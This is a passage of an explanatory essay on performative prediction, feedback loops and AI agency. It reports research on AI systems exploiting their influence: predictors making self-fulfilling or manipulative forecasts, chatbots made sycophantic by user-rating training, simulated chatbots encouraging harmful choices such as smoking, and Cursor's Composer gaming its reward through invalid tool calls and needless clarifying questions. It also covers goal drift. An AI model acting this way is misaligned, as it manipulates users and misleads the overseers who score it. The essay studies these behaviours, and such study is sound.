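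A forecaster can get around this by randomizing. Perdomo considers a case where people's reactions make an outcome's probability 0.01 higher than any forecast up to 0.5 and 0.01 lower than any forecast above that, so no single forecast is correct. But if the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 0.5 and a number very slightly above it, the errors cancel, and the average forecast matches the average outcome. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can always find randomized forecasts that pass a chosen set of such checks, however abruptly people react, if its forecasts affect only the outcomes and not the information it starts from. The forecaster runs an algorithm that corrects its forecasts as results come in, saves each version, and picks a saved version at random for each new forecast. With *n* observations, the remaining error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

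*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this approach to any *no-regret* algorithm, meaning one whose average loss eventually comes close to that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. A random mixture of the models such an algorithm produces is stable, even when no single stable model exists or one would be extremely hard to compute. Each deployed model affects real people, so fewer deployments are better. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) gives a procedure that finds a stable mixture with exponentially fewer deployments than earlier methods, without assuming anything about how predictions affect the data.

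Stable forecasts are now much easier to find, but they may not be worth having. In Perdomo's example, the randomized forecaster has an expected squared error of about 0.25, the highest that any forecast could have in that setting. Announcing 0 would make the event happen only 1 per cent of the time and reduce the error to 0.01, and announcing 1 would do equally well by making the event nearly certain. Perdomo concludes that a good predictor has to steer outcomes as well as match them. That is reasonable for a hospital that forecasts disease in order to prevent it. But steering only to improve a predictor's score takes no account of whether the event happens, which probably matters to anyone affected by it.

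### Whether a retrained forecaster has a purpose

Merton thought that predictions could affect what they predict only in human affairs, since forecasting the return of Halley's comet doesn't change its orbit. According to Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum offered a counterexample, a fire-control system, which obeys only natural laws. Such a system might predict that a shot will miss, use that prediction as an error signal to correct the aim, and so make the prediction false. Similar machines led Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow to their definition of purpose.

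The retrained ticket forecaster also uses its error to correct itself. When it announces 0.3 and 45 per cent of concerts sell out, the difference of 0.15 determines its next forecast. This gives it a purpose on a literal reading of the 1943 definition. It also has one on the stricter reading, which excludes systems that change only their own estimates, because every revision changes how many concerts sell out. The same software would fail the stricter reading if the site kept refitting it but stopped publishing its forecasts, because nobody would read them and the revisions would no longer affect sales.

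Even if it has a purpose, that purpose isn't to sell tickets. Suppose a recession lowers every concert's chance of selling out by 0.1, so that f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p. If the site kept announcing 0.6, the sell-out rate would fall to 0.5. Retraining lowers the forecast, which discourages buyers further, and the rate settles at 0.4. The thermostat in the earlier example reduced a disturbance to a tenth of its size, but retraining doubles this one through positive feedback. Under Powers's test, the controlled variable would therefore be the forecast error, which negative feedback returns to zero, and not the sell-out rate.

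With a different audience, the same software would partly stabilize sales, and so would look like a weak thermostat for concert attendance. If the prospect of a crowd put buyers off, so that f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p, the self-consistent forecast would again be 0.6. The recession would now reduce the sell-out rate only to 0.53, because lower forecasts would attract some buyers back.

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats a prediction as a cause of the outcome and deploying a predictive model as an intervention. An experimenter can therefore apply the causal definition by changing the forecast's effect on the outcome. For example, if everyone stopped reading the ticket site, sales would fall and retraining would lower the forecast to 0.3. This drop looks like adaptation to a loss of influence, but the forecast would fall the same way if concerts became less popular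 for some other reason.

A better experiment removes the forecast's influence but keeps the present sell-out rate. Suppose people stop reading the site just as the bands become more popular, so that every concert sells out with probability 0.6 whatever the site announces. The retrained forecaster, which did not choose its output for its effect on sales, keeps announcing 0.6. A forecaster that chose the best-scoring announcement would switch from 1.0 to 0.6, because it had exaggerated to increase sales and exaggerating would no longer help.

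The causal definition still gives the retrained forecaster a modest goal if retraining counts as part of the system. If the company scored forecasts against a coin toss instead of ticket sales, retraining would move the forecasts to 0.5, however many concerts sold out. Like the output of the program that sorts photographs of cats and dogs, the forecasts adapt to how they are scored. But *Discovering Agents* guarantees its results only for agents that choose the best available rule, and retraining ends at an expected error of 0.24 when 0.20 is available.

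Under the causal definition, the retrained forecaster aims at accuracy rather than any particular level of sales, and only the forecaster that announces 1.0 acts as an agent toward its audience. The feedback criterion gives nearly the opposite result. A program that already knew the reaction function could announce 1.0 for every concert without receiving any report of the results. Because it would have no run-time or retraining loop to correct its error of 0.2, the criterion would count it as having no goal, even though it chooses its forecasts for their effect on ticket sales.

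## Reducing error by changing the world instead of the forecast

Suppose a ticket site forecasts that a concert will sell all 500 tickets. An hour before the doors open, it has sold 480, and nobody else is buying. The site can lower its forecast to 480, or it can buy the last 20 tickets itself. Either way the error falls to zero, and someone who saw only the error couldn't tell which the site had done.

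Philosophers call this a difference in *direction of fit*. Their standard illustration comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's 1957 book *Intention*. In Miracchi and Carter's retelling (*Refitting the mirrors*, 2022), a man goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and lists what he buys. If both lists include butter but the man has margarine in his basket, the shopper's mistake is in what he bought and the detective's is in what he wrote. Thompson's encyclopedia entry on the book (*Intention*, 1998) distinguishes the two by what each would change to fix the mismatch, which is the list for the detective and the basket for the shopper. Similarly, a belief ought to fit the world, while a desire is satisfied when the world comes to fit it.

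The contrast is harder to draw for forecasts. Kissine (2007), in *Direction of Fit*, asks how a mistaken belief about the future differs from an unsatisfied desire. If one person believes it will rain tomorrow, another wants it to, and the day stays dry, the world matches neither the belief nor the desire. Kissine considers it only a metaphor to say that the belief is at fault in the first case and the world in the second. For a machine, at least, an engineer can test the difference by creating an error and recording what the machine changes. If the engineer secretly pours extra water into a rain gauge, a forecasting program changes its forecasts and leaves the gauge alone.

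Miracchi and Carter object to sorting whole states of mind in this way, because they think beliefs and purposeful activities are both subject to both kinds of constraint. For instance, a shopper who learns that the town has run out of butter should change the list. It is therefore safer to apply direction of fit to a particular correction than to a whole system. A car's navigation system, for example, revises its estimate of the car's position to match where the car is, and also gives directions that bring the car to its destination.

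### Action as a prediction that comes true

*Active inference*, a theory of the brain associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, treats perception and action as two ways to reduce prediction error. *Predictive Coding* (2021), a review of the field, describes perception as updating predictions to match sensory data, and action as forcing the data to match the predictions. On this theory, the brain raises an arm by predicting how the arm will feel when it is up.

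Parr, Ramstead and Friston (2025), in *Priors and proprioceptive predictions*, explain how reflexes could do this. Receptors in a muscle signal its length and how fast the length is changing. Cells in the spinal cord subtract the brain's prediction from this signal, and the difference drives the nerve cell that contracts the muscle. The contraction changes the signal until it matches the prediction. The reflex is then a closed loop with the prediction as its reference value. Parr and colleagues use "prediction" to mean a running estimate of what the sensory signal should be now, not necessarily a forecast of some later time.

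The brain's confidence in a prediction works like a thermostat's gain, because it determines how strongly the muscle reacts to a given error. Parr and colleagues support this with evidence from disease. Damage to the pathways from the brain to the spinal cord can leave patients with exaggerated reflexes, as if the gain were too high. In simulations, overestimating how smoothly signals vary produces slow swings during reaching, much like those of patients with cerebellar disease. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had connected the cerebellum with feedback because such patients spilled water. But a control engineer could explain these symptoms without calling the reference value a prediction, so they are better evidence for a feedback loop than for the theory's use of that term.

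In the heated room, a stored 20 was a forecast if the machine revised it, and a reference value if the machine held it fixed and ran the furnace. Active inference also allows cases in between. Suppose the thermometer again reads 18. In a simplified version, the machine replaces its prediction with a weighted average of the old prediction and the reading, then runs the furnace to close the remaining gap. If the old prediction has nine times the weight of the reading, the new prediction is 19.8 and the furnace has to warm the room by 1.8 degrees. If the reading has nine times the weight, the new prediction is 18.2 and the furnace has to warm the room by 0.2 degrees.

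*The free energy principle for action and perception* (2017) describes the extreme case, in which perception alone can't meet an organism's expectations and the organism has to act to satisfy them. The expectations then in effect encode its desires. But an expectation can work this way only if the system has some means of acting. A printed timetable's prediction that a train will leave at 9:05 never changes, but the timetable has no way to make the train leave on time.

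### Whether one prediction can be both belief and desire

Some proponents of active inference conclude that desires are just predictions. In their view, a hungry rat presses a lever because it expects not to be hungry in the future, and so expects to press the lever. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020) object in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* that a single state can't serve as both a belief and a desire.

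Someone reaching for a mug needs to register both that their hand is still by their side and that it should be around the mug. If one prediction does both jobs, it must start out false, and the brain must discount the evidence that would correct it. Yon and colleagues point out that the weighting is zero-sum, as in the machine's average, where more weight for the prediction meant less for the thermometer. The theory therefore implies that people don't perceive a movement until they complete it. But people monitor their hands while reaching, and they correct the movement if something disturbs it. *Active inference and speech motor control* repeats the objection and adds that people can believe one outcome is the most likely while desiring another. Yon and colleagues also cite drug addiction, in which people may expect a drug to be unrewarding and still feel strongly compelled to take it.

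Defenders of the theory have replied in different ways. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, build on the idea that the brain prioritizes certain predictions, which they call "first priors", and that these can account for motivation. Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, argues that the division between belief and desire is unnecessary, and defines desire as a kind of inference that runs from a person's emotional state down to confidence in particular actions. *Active Inference* (2026), which proposes using the theory to assess agency in AI systems, instead maintains that the theory separates beliefs, which encode what an agent takes to be true, from preferences, which encode what it wants.

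That last reply concedes most of what Yon and colleagues asked for. The appeal to priorities probably does too, because a prediction that keeps its priority whatever the evidence is in effect a reference value. Even a thermostat needs a setting separate from its reading, or it would have no error to correct. *Predictive Coding* also acknowledges that something outside the inference has to supply the goals. So active inference shows how a prediction could serve as a reference value, but it gives no reason to think an accurate forecaster already has one.

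### One extra arrow

A forecasting program can affect the world indirectly if people act on its forecasts. Whether it will use that influence to reduce its error depends partly on how its developers score it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) shows this with two diagrams of a program that answers questions. In these diagrams, squares stand for a system's decisions, diamonds for what it is trying to maximise, and arrows for what affects what.

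One diagram represents ordinary supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that already have correct answers, or *labels*. The reward depends on the program's answer and the label, but no arrow runs from the answer to the label. For example, when a program names the object in a photograph, its answer doesn't change what the photograph shows. The program can get more reward only by giving better answers, so it has no incentive to influence anything. Everitt and colleagues note that this arrangement is sometimes called tool AI.

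The other diagram adds an arrow from the answer to the state of the world that determines the label. Suppose a program predicts share prices, and its developers score each prediction after traders have acted on it. The program then has an incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies. For example, it might predict that a company's shares will be worth nothing in a week. If traders trust the prediction enough, the company may quickly go bankrupt, and the program gets full reward.

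The arrow affects the program's behaviour only if it exists while the program is learning. A program frozen after training no longer receives any reward. Everitt and colleagues argue that it keeps acting as if it were maximising the reward from its training, so we can still predict its behaviour from this fictional reward. On their account, a program trained on labels that were independent of its answers keeps answering as if its answers had no effect on the labels, even after it is deployed and they do.

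But the diagrams show which behaviour would score well, and a learner may never find that behaviour. For example, the retrained ticket forecaster settled on an accurate forecast of 0.6, even though its diagram had the extra arrow and a false forecast of 1.0 would have scored better.

### A prediction problem with a way to cheat

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied when a learner exploits its influence on the data it receives. They call a change in that data caused by the learner's own behaviour *auto-induced distributional shift*. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance, and *revealed* if a learner with enough capacity and experience would learn it more often than chance. An incentive that is present but not revealed is *hidden*. For example, a content recommender scored on how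 well it predicts clicks could improve its score by driving away users who are hard to predict, but this incentive stays hidden if training doesn't account for how today's recommendations affect who uses the system tomorrow.

To find out which training methods reveal such incentives, Krueger and colleagues designed simple tests. In one, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, and its loss is the squared error. The best prediction for both is therefore 0. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes perfectly predictable. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now, but can reduce later error by more than that if the other number varies enough. A learner fails the test to the extent that it makes this false prediction.

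Krueger and colleagues found that ordinary training with gradient descent passed the test. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a learner's settings in the direction that reduces its current error. The false prediction increases this error, so each adjustment pushes the prediction back towards 0.

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer selection loop called population-based training. It trains many learners in parallel and, after each interval, replaces the worst-performing 20 per cent with copies of learners from the best 20 per cent. It also randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. They didn't change the measure of performance, yet large populations now often failed. A learner whose false prediction has already made the other number predictable can have a lower error at the end of an interval, so the loop copies it. Failure was more common with shorter intervals, because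 selection happened more often, and with larger populations, because they were more likely to contain an unusual learner worth copying.

In another test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues trained the agents to maximize only their score in the current round, so they should all defect. Agents trained without an outer loop almost always did, but when an outer loop selected among a large population, the agents often cooperated.

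Part of the reason is that selection depends on an agent's performance over a longer period than its own training does. But population-based training also produced cooperation when it selected after every round, so this can't be the only reason. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also favors cooperators because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, and so is probably collecting the extra point.

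The researchers tested this explanation without an outer loop, using *Q-learning*, which estimates the average reward of each action. The agent seldom changed its behaviour, so it mostly cooperated just after cooperating and defected just after defecting. This made cooperation look better for the current round than it was. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time, and such failures persisted in some runs of 50,000 steps. However, the agent always learned to defect unless the researchers gave it one invented memory of defecting and set the game's first state to cooperation. The result still shows that a designer can't rule out the behaviour just by removing the outer loop and setting the learner to ignore the future.

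### A simulated news site, and an attempted remedy

Krueger and colleagues next simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommender learned to predict which article each user would click. Showing a user an article increased that user type's interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Recommendations were therefore certain to change the audience, and the researchers tested whether selection would increase that change.

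Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with 20 recommenders each, with and without selection for accuracy every ten steps. Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests sooner and by more, and it changed the mix of users faster. In many cases only one type of user remained after a few hundred steps. At the same level of accuracy, recommenders under selection caused larger changes than the others when accuracy was above about 60 per cent, and smaller changes when it was below that. The researchers infer that only fairly strong performers could exploit the incentive.

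These results held only if the site started with a roughly even mix of users and the mix could change faster than users' interests. Krueger and colleagues call the simulation an extremely crude representation of reality. The simulation is good evidence that selection for accuracy can increase a recommender's influence on its users, but it provides little information about how much this happens on real news sites.

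They proposed *context swapping* as a remedy, in which learners rotate through separate copies of the environment. If a learner sacrifices accuracy now to make the next prediction easier, another learner gets the benefit because the first has moved to a different copy. This reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary training and completely prevented Q-learning agents from settling on cooperation. The exception was a population of ten with selection after every round, where agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

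Context swapping didn't work for the news recommender. Combined with selection, it made no significant difference to how much or how fast users changed, and without selection it mainly hampered learning. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable for this case because the copies of the site develop different audiences, and the best recommendations for one may be poor for another. Real audiences would presumably differ too, so a method that needs interchangeable environments may have limited use. Even a complete remedy would only remove the incentive to change users, and a recommender could still change them by accident.

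*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) reports a later experiment in a toy environment comparing two ways of correcting models that had already learned to make manipulative predictions. A scoring rule that made predictors compete with each other corrected the models faster and more fully than removing the incentive to manipulate did.

### The Predict-O-Matic and training on past data

In 2019 Abram Demski wrote a story about a forecasting machine called the Predict-O-Matic. In it, he explores whether a machine trained only to make accurate predictions would start to manipulate the world through self-fulfilling prophecies, even though nobody designed it to. The answer depends on how the machine learned and what data it learned from.

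Suppose developers train a model by gradient descent on twenty years of share prices. Traders set those prices before the model existed, so its outputs could not have affected them, and training could not have rewarded it for moving a price. This conclusion agrees with Everitt and colleagues' diagram of independent labels.

If the developers keep updating the model on prices that its forecasts affected, they create a retraining loop. Each update still treats the recorded price as fixed and moves the forecast closer to it. Oesterheld and colleagues note that such training can lead to self-consistent forecasts without rewarding influence on the outcome. The result may still be terrible, as when a newspaper's forecast of a bank run settles at 90 per cent, but nothing selected that forecast for being self-fulfilling.

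An outer selection loop works differently because it compares total results. If a company runs a hundred versions of the model and keeps those with the best record on live forecasts, it will favour any version whose forecasts make prices easier to predict. This can happen even if no version represents its own influence, as long as the versions differ and the influence improves their scores.

A model trained only on the past could still behave in a new way once people start to use it. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) agree that training on historical data doesn't reward a model for taking its own influence into account. But they point out that it doesn't penalise this either, because the data include no cases in which the model's output could have changed the outcome and the right answer was to ignore that influence. The data probably do include people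 reasoning about how others will react to their forecasts. How the model treats its own influence therefore depends on how it generalises, so Everitt and colleagues' claim that it will act as if it had no influence is less certain.

Hubinger and colleagues imagine asking such a model for the price of a share a year from now. If the model predicts that its users will trade on the answer, it has to account for their reaction. It might forecast a fall, which would lead people to sell and so cause the fall. Each owner does better by selling, even though the owners as a group would prefer the price to rise, so people won't necessarily prevent an unwelcome forecast from coming true.

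A model can account for the world's reaction to its forecast without exploiting that reaction. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a model that only adjusts its prediction to match its beliefs about the world, while those beliefs change in response to the prediction. It can settle only on a self-consistent forecast, but it does not favour one such forecast over another. The danger that Hubinger and colleagues describe arises if the model chooses among possible forecasts by how accurate each would turn out to be. It would then favour forecasts that lead to stable, predictable situations, which may be very bad for people, since dead people are easier to predict than living ones. If people refuse to act on forecasts of obvious disasters, such a model would select forecasts that lead to predictable futures that only seem good.

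Hubinger and colleagues assume only that it is plausible for models to maximise accuracy in this way, not that they generally will. Their argument shows that training on past data doesn't exclude the behaviour, which is much weaker than showing that models acquire it. For now, the experiments with outer selection loops are better evidence of one way it can arise.

### Four routes to exploiting influence

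Hudson lists four main ways in which a predictor could come to exploit its influence even if nobody deliberately trains it to:

1. The model searches through possible predictions and chooses by expected score, either because programmers designed it to search or because it learned to.
2. Some selection pressure other than gradient descent favours influential predictors. Population-based training is one example and economic competition is another.
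3. A model trained only on historical data generalises in this way when it enters a setting where it knows that it can affect the outcome.
4. Developers create powerful models by some process other than gradient-based updating.

For search to reduce error by changing the world, it must also account for the effect of announcing each prediction. The route planner built on the assumption that drivers would follow its directions searched through many routes, but its search left out the display's effect on drivers. Competition doesn't require any particular kind of program. Customers who choose the forecasting firm with the best record reward a firm that causes what it predicts as much as one that foresees it.

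Krueger and colleagues' tests come close to a controlled comparison between being in a feedback loop and choosing outputs for their effects through it. The learners with and without outer selection faced the same prediction problem, and a prediction above 0.5 had the same effect on the next step for all of them, so all were in the same loop. If the researchers cut the connection between the false prediction and the next step and repeated the training, gradient descent alone would still produce predictions near 0, because it never favoured the false prediction. Selection would stop favouring it, because the false prediction would now add to the error without making anything easier to predict. So only the learners under selection made their predictions because of the effect on the next step.

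The share-price model could be the reverse case, like a ticket program that can already predict how buyers will react. If it selected even one forecast because of how that forecast would affect traders, it would be acting as an agent without ever having been in a feedback loop.

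## Language models placed in feedback loops

A language model predicts the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a text. Developers can keep the model roughly the same and change only the feedback loops around it. The table lists four common arrangements.

| Arrangement | Run-time loop | Retraining loop | Selection loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained only to predict text | Not closed | Closed if the training text includes earlier models' output | Not closed if developers compare versions on stored text |
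| The same model answering one question | Closed only through the model's own words | Not closed unless the answer enters later training data | Not closed |
| Model trained on how people receive its answers | The same as for a single answer | Closed | Closed if users' reactions decide which version survives |
| Model calling tools and reading the results | Closed | Closed only if developers train on what happened | Closed only if results in use decide which version survives |

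### From predicting text to answering a question

During pretraining, a language model predicts each next token in existing text and adjusts its weights to reduce the error. If a sentence ends in "mat" and the model gave that word a probability of 5 per cent, the adjustment raises the probability but does not change the sentence. The model has a purpose on a literal reading of the 1943 definition, but not on the stricter reading, because it changes only its own estimates.

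A language model answers a question by choosing a token, adding it to the text, and processing the longer text before choosing the next one. Its output therefore becomes part of its input, as Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) point out in *Predictive Minds*. This is a very small run-time loop. Suppose a model has written the first line of a couplet, ending in "light", and someone changes that word to "moon". A good model will now end the second line with "soon" instead of "night". If someone hides the first line, the rhyme fails. The rhyme is therefore a controlled variable by Powers's test.

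The model does not control anything outside the text in this way. If it writes a recipe and the cake collapses, it receives no signal about the cake, so the loop is open, like that of a route planner that receives no data on where the car went. A cook who types "it collapsed" closes the loop manually, and the model can then correct the recipe in its next answer.

### Training on people's reactions

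Users of Meta's chatbot can attach a heart to an answer, and do so for about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a million past answers to predict which would get a heart. They had the chatbot write four answers to each prompt and trained it toward the one the model scored highest. Separate training tasks rewarded helpfulness and safety.

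The researchers tested three versions of the chatbot on live users, with at least a million prompts for each. A small weight on the heart score raised the rate of hearts by 9.7 per cent over the version that ignored hearts, and a larger weight raised it by 28 per cent. The chatbot's tone became noticeably more bubbly, and its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Too much weight on hearts could also produce repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because people often use a heart to close a conversation.

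Meta's training compared possible answers by the reaction each would probably get, whereas the retrained ticket site moved its forecast toward whatever had happened. If users came to prefer curt answers and Meta refitted its heart predictor, the same procedure would produce a curt chatbot. The chatbot and its training together therefore pass the causal test, with hearts as a goal. The finished chatbot on its own might stay bubbly even after users tired of that tone.

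Reactions can also determine which version people get. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average heart score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. Han and colleagues suggest using the score, along with other checks, to block bad releases. That would create a feedback loop in which versions are selected partly by predicted reactions.

OpenAI had trouble with both kinds of loop in April 2025, when it released an update to its GPT-4o model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said, as quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that this weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from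 its failed ChatGPT update* reports that small user tests had given no cause for alarm, although some experts had concerns about the model's manner. OpenAI was selecting by results both when it released the update, because its test results were positive, and when it began withdrawing it three days later.

A chatbot can also earn better ratings by changing what its users do. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes simulated conversations in which, for example, a user asks whether to try smoking, acts on the advice, and gives feedback afterwards. Training made the chatbot more likely to encourage the harmful choice when that choice would raise the later feedback. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows that training can produce this behavior, but not how often it occurs in real chatbots. Still, the training clearly selected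 advice for its effect on the user's actions.

### Tools in a loop

People who build software with language models now usually use "agent" to mean a model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", the wording in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (Willison, 2025). The model outputs a request for an action, such as editing a file, and the surrounding software, called the *harness*, carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. If a program's tests fail, the model can read the error messages and edit the file again.

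Such a system easily meets the 1943 definition. The reference value is a program that passes its tests, the test run is the sensor, and the failures guide the next edit. Willison says "to achieve a goal" means that the loop has a stopping condition, which is close to the "final condition" that Rosenblueth and colleagues used to define a goal.

The definitions differ in what they require before the loop ends. A model that tries every four-digit code on a lock, in order, until the lock opens is running a tool in a loop with a stopping condition, but a failed attempt only moves it to the next code on the list. Rosenblueth and colleagues would require the margin of error to guide the search. A thermostat meets that requirement, since its error guides everything it does, but it never finishes.

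Willison's definition also makes it easier to answer Taylor's question of how an observer could know which final condition is the goal. An agent of this kind usually has its goal written in its instructions before it starts. Willison considered specifying that the user sets the goal, but didn't because some agents get their goals from other language models. Whether the goal comes from a user or another model, the instructions show what the system was asked to do, but finding out what it steers toward takes experiments.

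Builders have only recently, and only partly, agreed on what "agent" means. Willison had collected 211 definitions of the word from people on Twitter. Bent complains in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) that two papers at one AI conference used it for a hierarchy of language models making medical decisions and for robots learning to play hide and seek. Bent would require an agent to have a lasting, measurable effect on its environment, to pursue goals through plans of several steps, and to keep track of the environment's state between interactions. A basic chatbot doesn't qualify, and neither does a thermostat, because Bent excludes systems that only react.

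*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's description of agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf" with Anthropic's description of systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Neither explicitly requires feedback. For example, a program that booked a flight without checking whether the booking had gone through could meet OpenAI's description.

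Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, argues that feedback alone doesn't make a program an agent. Some data centres use programs that work like thermostats, comparing the state of their servers with a specified state and correcting any difference. Foster says that such a program executes a policy its developers wrote in advance. A language-model agent instead generates a course of action after it receives a goal. This makes the agent more flexible, but the difference is one of degree, since its weights are also fixed when it starts and, as Foster acknowledges, its tools and permissions limit what it can do.

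It also matters whether the agent is taken to be the model alone or the model together with its harness. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, describe the model as open loop and the harness as the controller that closes the loop, because the model retains nothing between steps except what the harness puts into its input. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 per cent with one harness and 55.4 per cent with another. Six leading models that shared the first harness differed by only 4.9 points.

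Those numbers are a good reason to judge the model and harness together, but calling the harness the controller is more doubtful. Getting a failed test to pass requires both the harness, which supplies the sensor and the actuator, and the model, which usually decides what to do about the failure, as the controller does in a thermostat.

### The loop that was missing in 2023

Kulveit and colleagues compare language models with active inference systems, which reduce prediction error both by revising their predictions and by acting. They treat training as the model's perception and its words as its actions. Those words affect the world because people carry out plans that a model wrote, other programs use its output, and some of its text ends up on the web.

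What models lacked in 2023, according to Kulveit and colleagues, was a tight loop from action back to perception. A new generation came out about once a year, and the effects of the old one mostly didn't reach its training data. They expected developers to close this gap in three ways, from slowest to fastest:

1. A model's output gets onto the web and into the next model's training text.
2. Developers use conversations with a model to fine-tune later versions of it.
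3. A model learns continuously from its outputs and users' responses.

They predicted that closing the loop would make models more agent-like, and that the models would change the world to match their own predictions even if nobody tried to make this happen.

For some products, the gap has almost disappeared. Composer, a model in the Cursor code editor, calls tools and reads the results within a task, which closes the run-time loop. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a retraining loop that can produce a new version every five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from user interactions, converts users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, and releases the new version if it passes a set of tests. It also compares versions on live users. In one comparison, 2.28 per cent more of the model's edits stayed in users' code, and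 3.13 per cent fewer users sent a dissatisfied follow-up.

The claim that the feedback loop is missing no longer holds for systems like Composer. But their loop rewards edits that users keep, not accurate predictions, so it can't confirm that a predictor would learn to make its predictions come true. The slower loop through web text wouldn't necessarily teach a predictor to do that either, because Krueger and colleagues' gradient-descent learners exploited their influence only when an outer loop selected among them. Kulveit and colleagues' prediction is therefore more plausible for models that developers also select by results.

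Two failures show what Composer's training selected for. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model had made an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. This avoided a bad score but didn't help the user's program. Cursor fixed it by counting invalid calls as failures. At another point, the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it got no penalty for code it hadn't written, and Cursor had to change the reward again. These repairs resemble moving the cheese in *Discovering Agents*, because the engineers changed how an output affected the score and training then changed the output.

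### Whether the loop keeps to its goal

Reading results gives a model a chance to correct its errors, but it may not use that chance fully. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how far models used the abilities they had:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (best score its abilities allow − random score).

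One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. Two blocks chosen at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. If a model measures blocks well enough to average 17 but averages only 16, it achieves half the improvement over chance that its ability allows, so its goal-directedness is 0.5. The score adjusts for ability because a system that fails may be directed at the goal but lack the skill to reach it. Arghal and colleagues' model, for instance, made more wrong moves in larger and more cluttered grids.

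The models in the block experiment could measure a block as often as they liked. A single reading of a 10-centimetre block was typically off by 1 centimetre, and the average of four readings by half that. Models took many readings when measuring was the whole task, but every model took fewer when it was the first step of a larger task, and most then chose worse blocks. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure more, and then built a poor pair of towers.

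Another task replaced one action in five with a random one, which tests more directly whether a model corrects for disturbances. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close to full goal-directedness on it, but neither did the task perfectly. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to be brief, so a low score could reflect that competing goal rather than weak pursuit of the task. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) used a grid game with noisy sensing and changing conditions, and also found a gap between solving a task and coping with disturbances. Some kinds of added noise helped some of its five models by changing how they explored.

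A model's goal may change during a longer task. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025), models managed a simulated stock portfolio with instructions either to maximize profit or to minimize carbon emissions. They then received news stories and emails that encouraged the other goal but did not order them to switch. The researchers measured drift as the drop in the percentage of its budget that a model invested in stocks that suited its assigned goal, compared with when there was no pressure. If the percentage fell from 80 to 60, drift was 0.2.

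When given a brief statement of the profit goal, the four models had drift scores from 0.51 to 0.93. A more emphatic instruction reduced drift considerably, and the best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Arike and colleagues found evidence that drift came partly from the models continuing patterns in their own growing record.

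In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on newer models and found almost no drift over 30 steps, except in the older GPT-4o-mini. They then gave the newer models a history in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the stated goal. In another test, the researchers let a model maximize profit for 15 steps and then changed its instructions to minimizing emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximizing profit, but the GPT and Gemini models switched at once.

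These results show a kind of feedback that the builders' definition leaves out. The run-time loop returns both the results of a model's actions and a record of the actions themselves, and each wrong purchase can make the next one more likely. This positive feedback competes with the negative feedback that should bring the portfolio back to its goal. A thermostat's set point, by contrast, doesn't change because the room has been at 15 degrees for an hour. For some agents, then, an operator who edits the instructions may also need to clear the history.

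### Gwern's argument and its record

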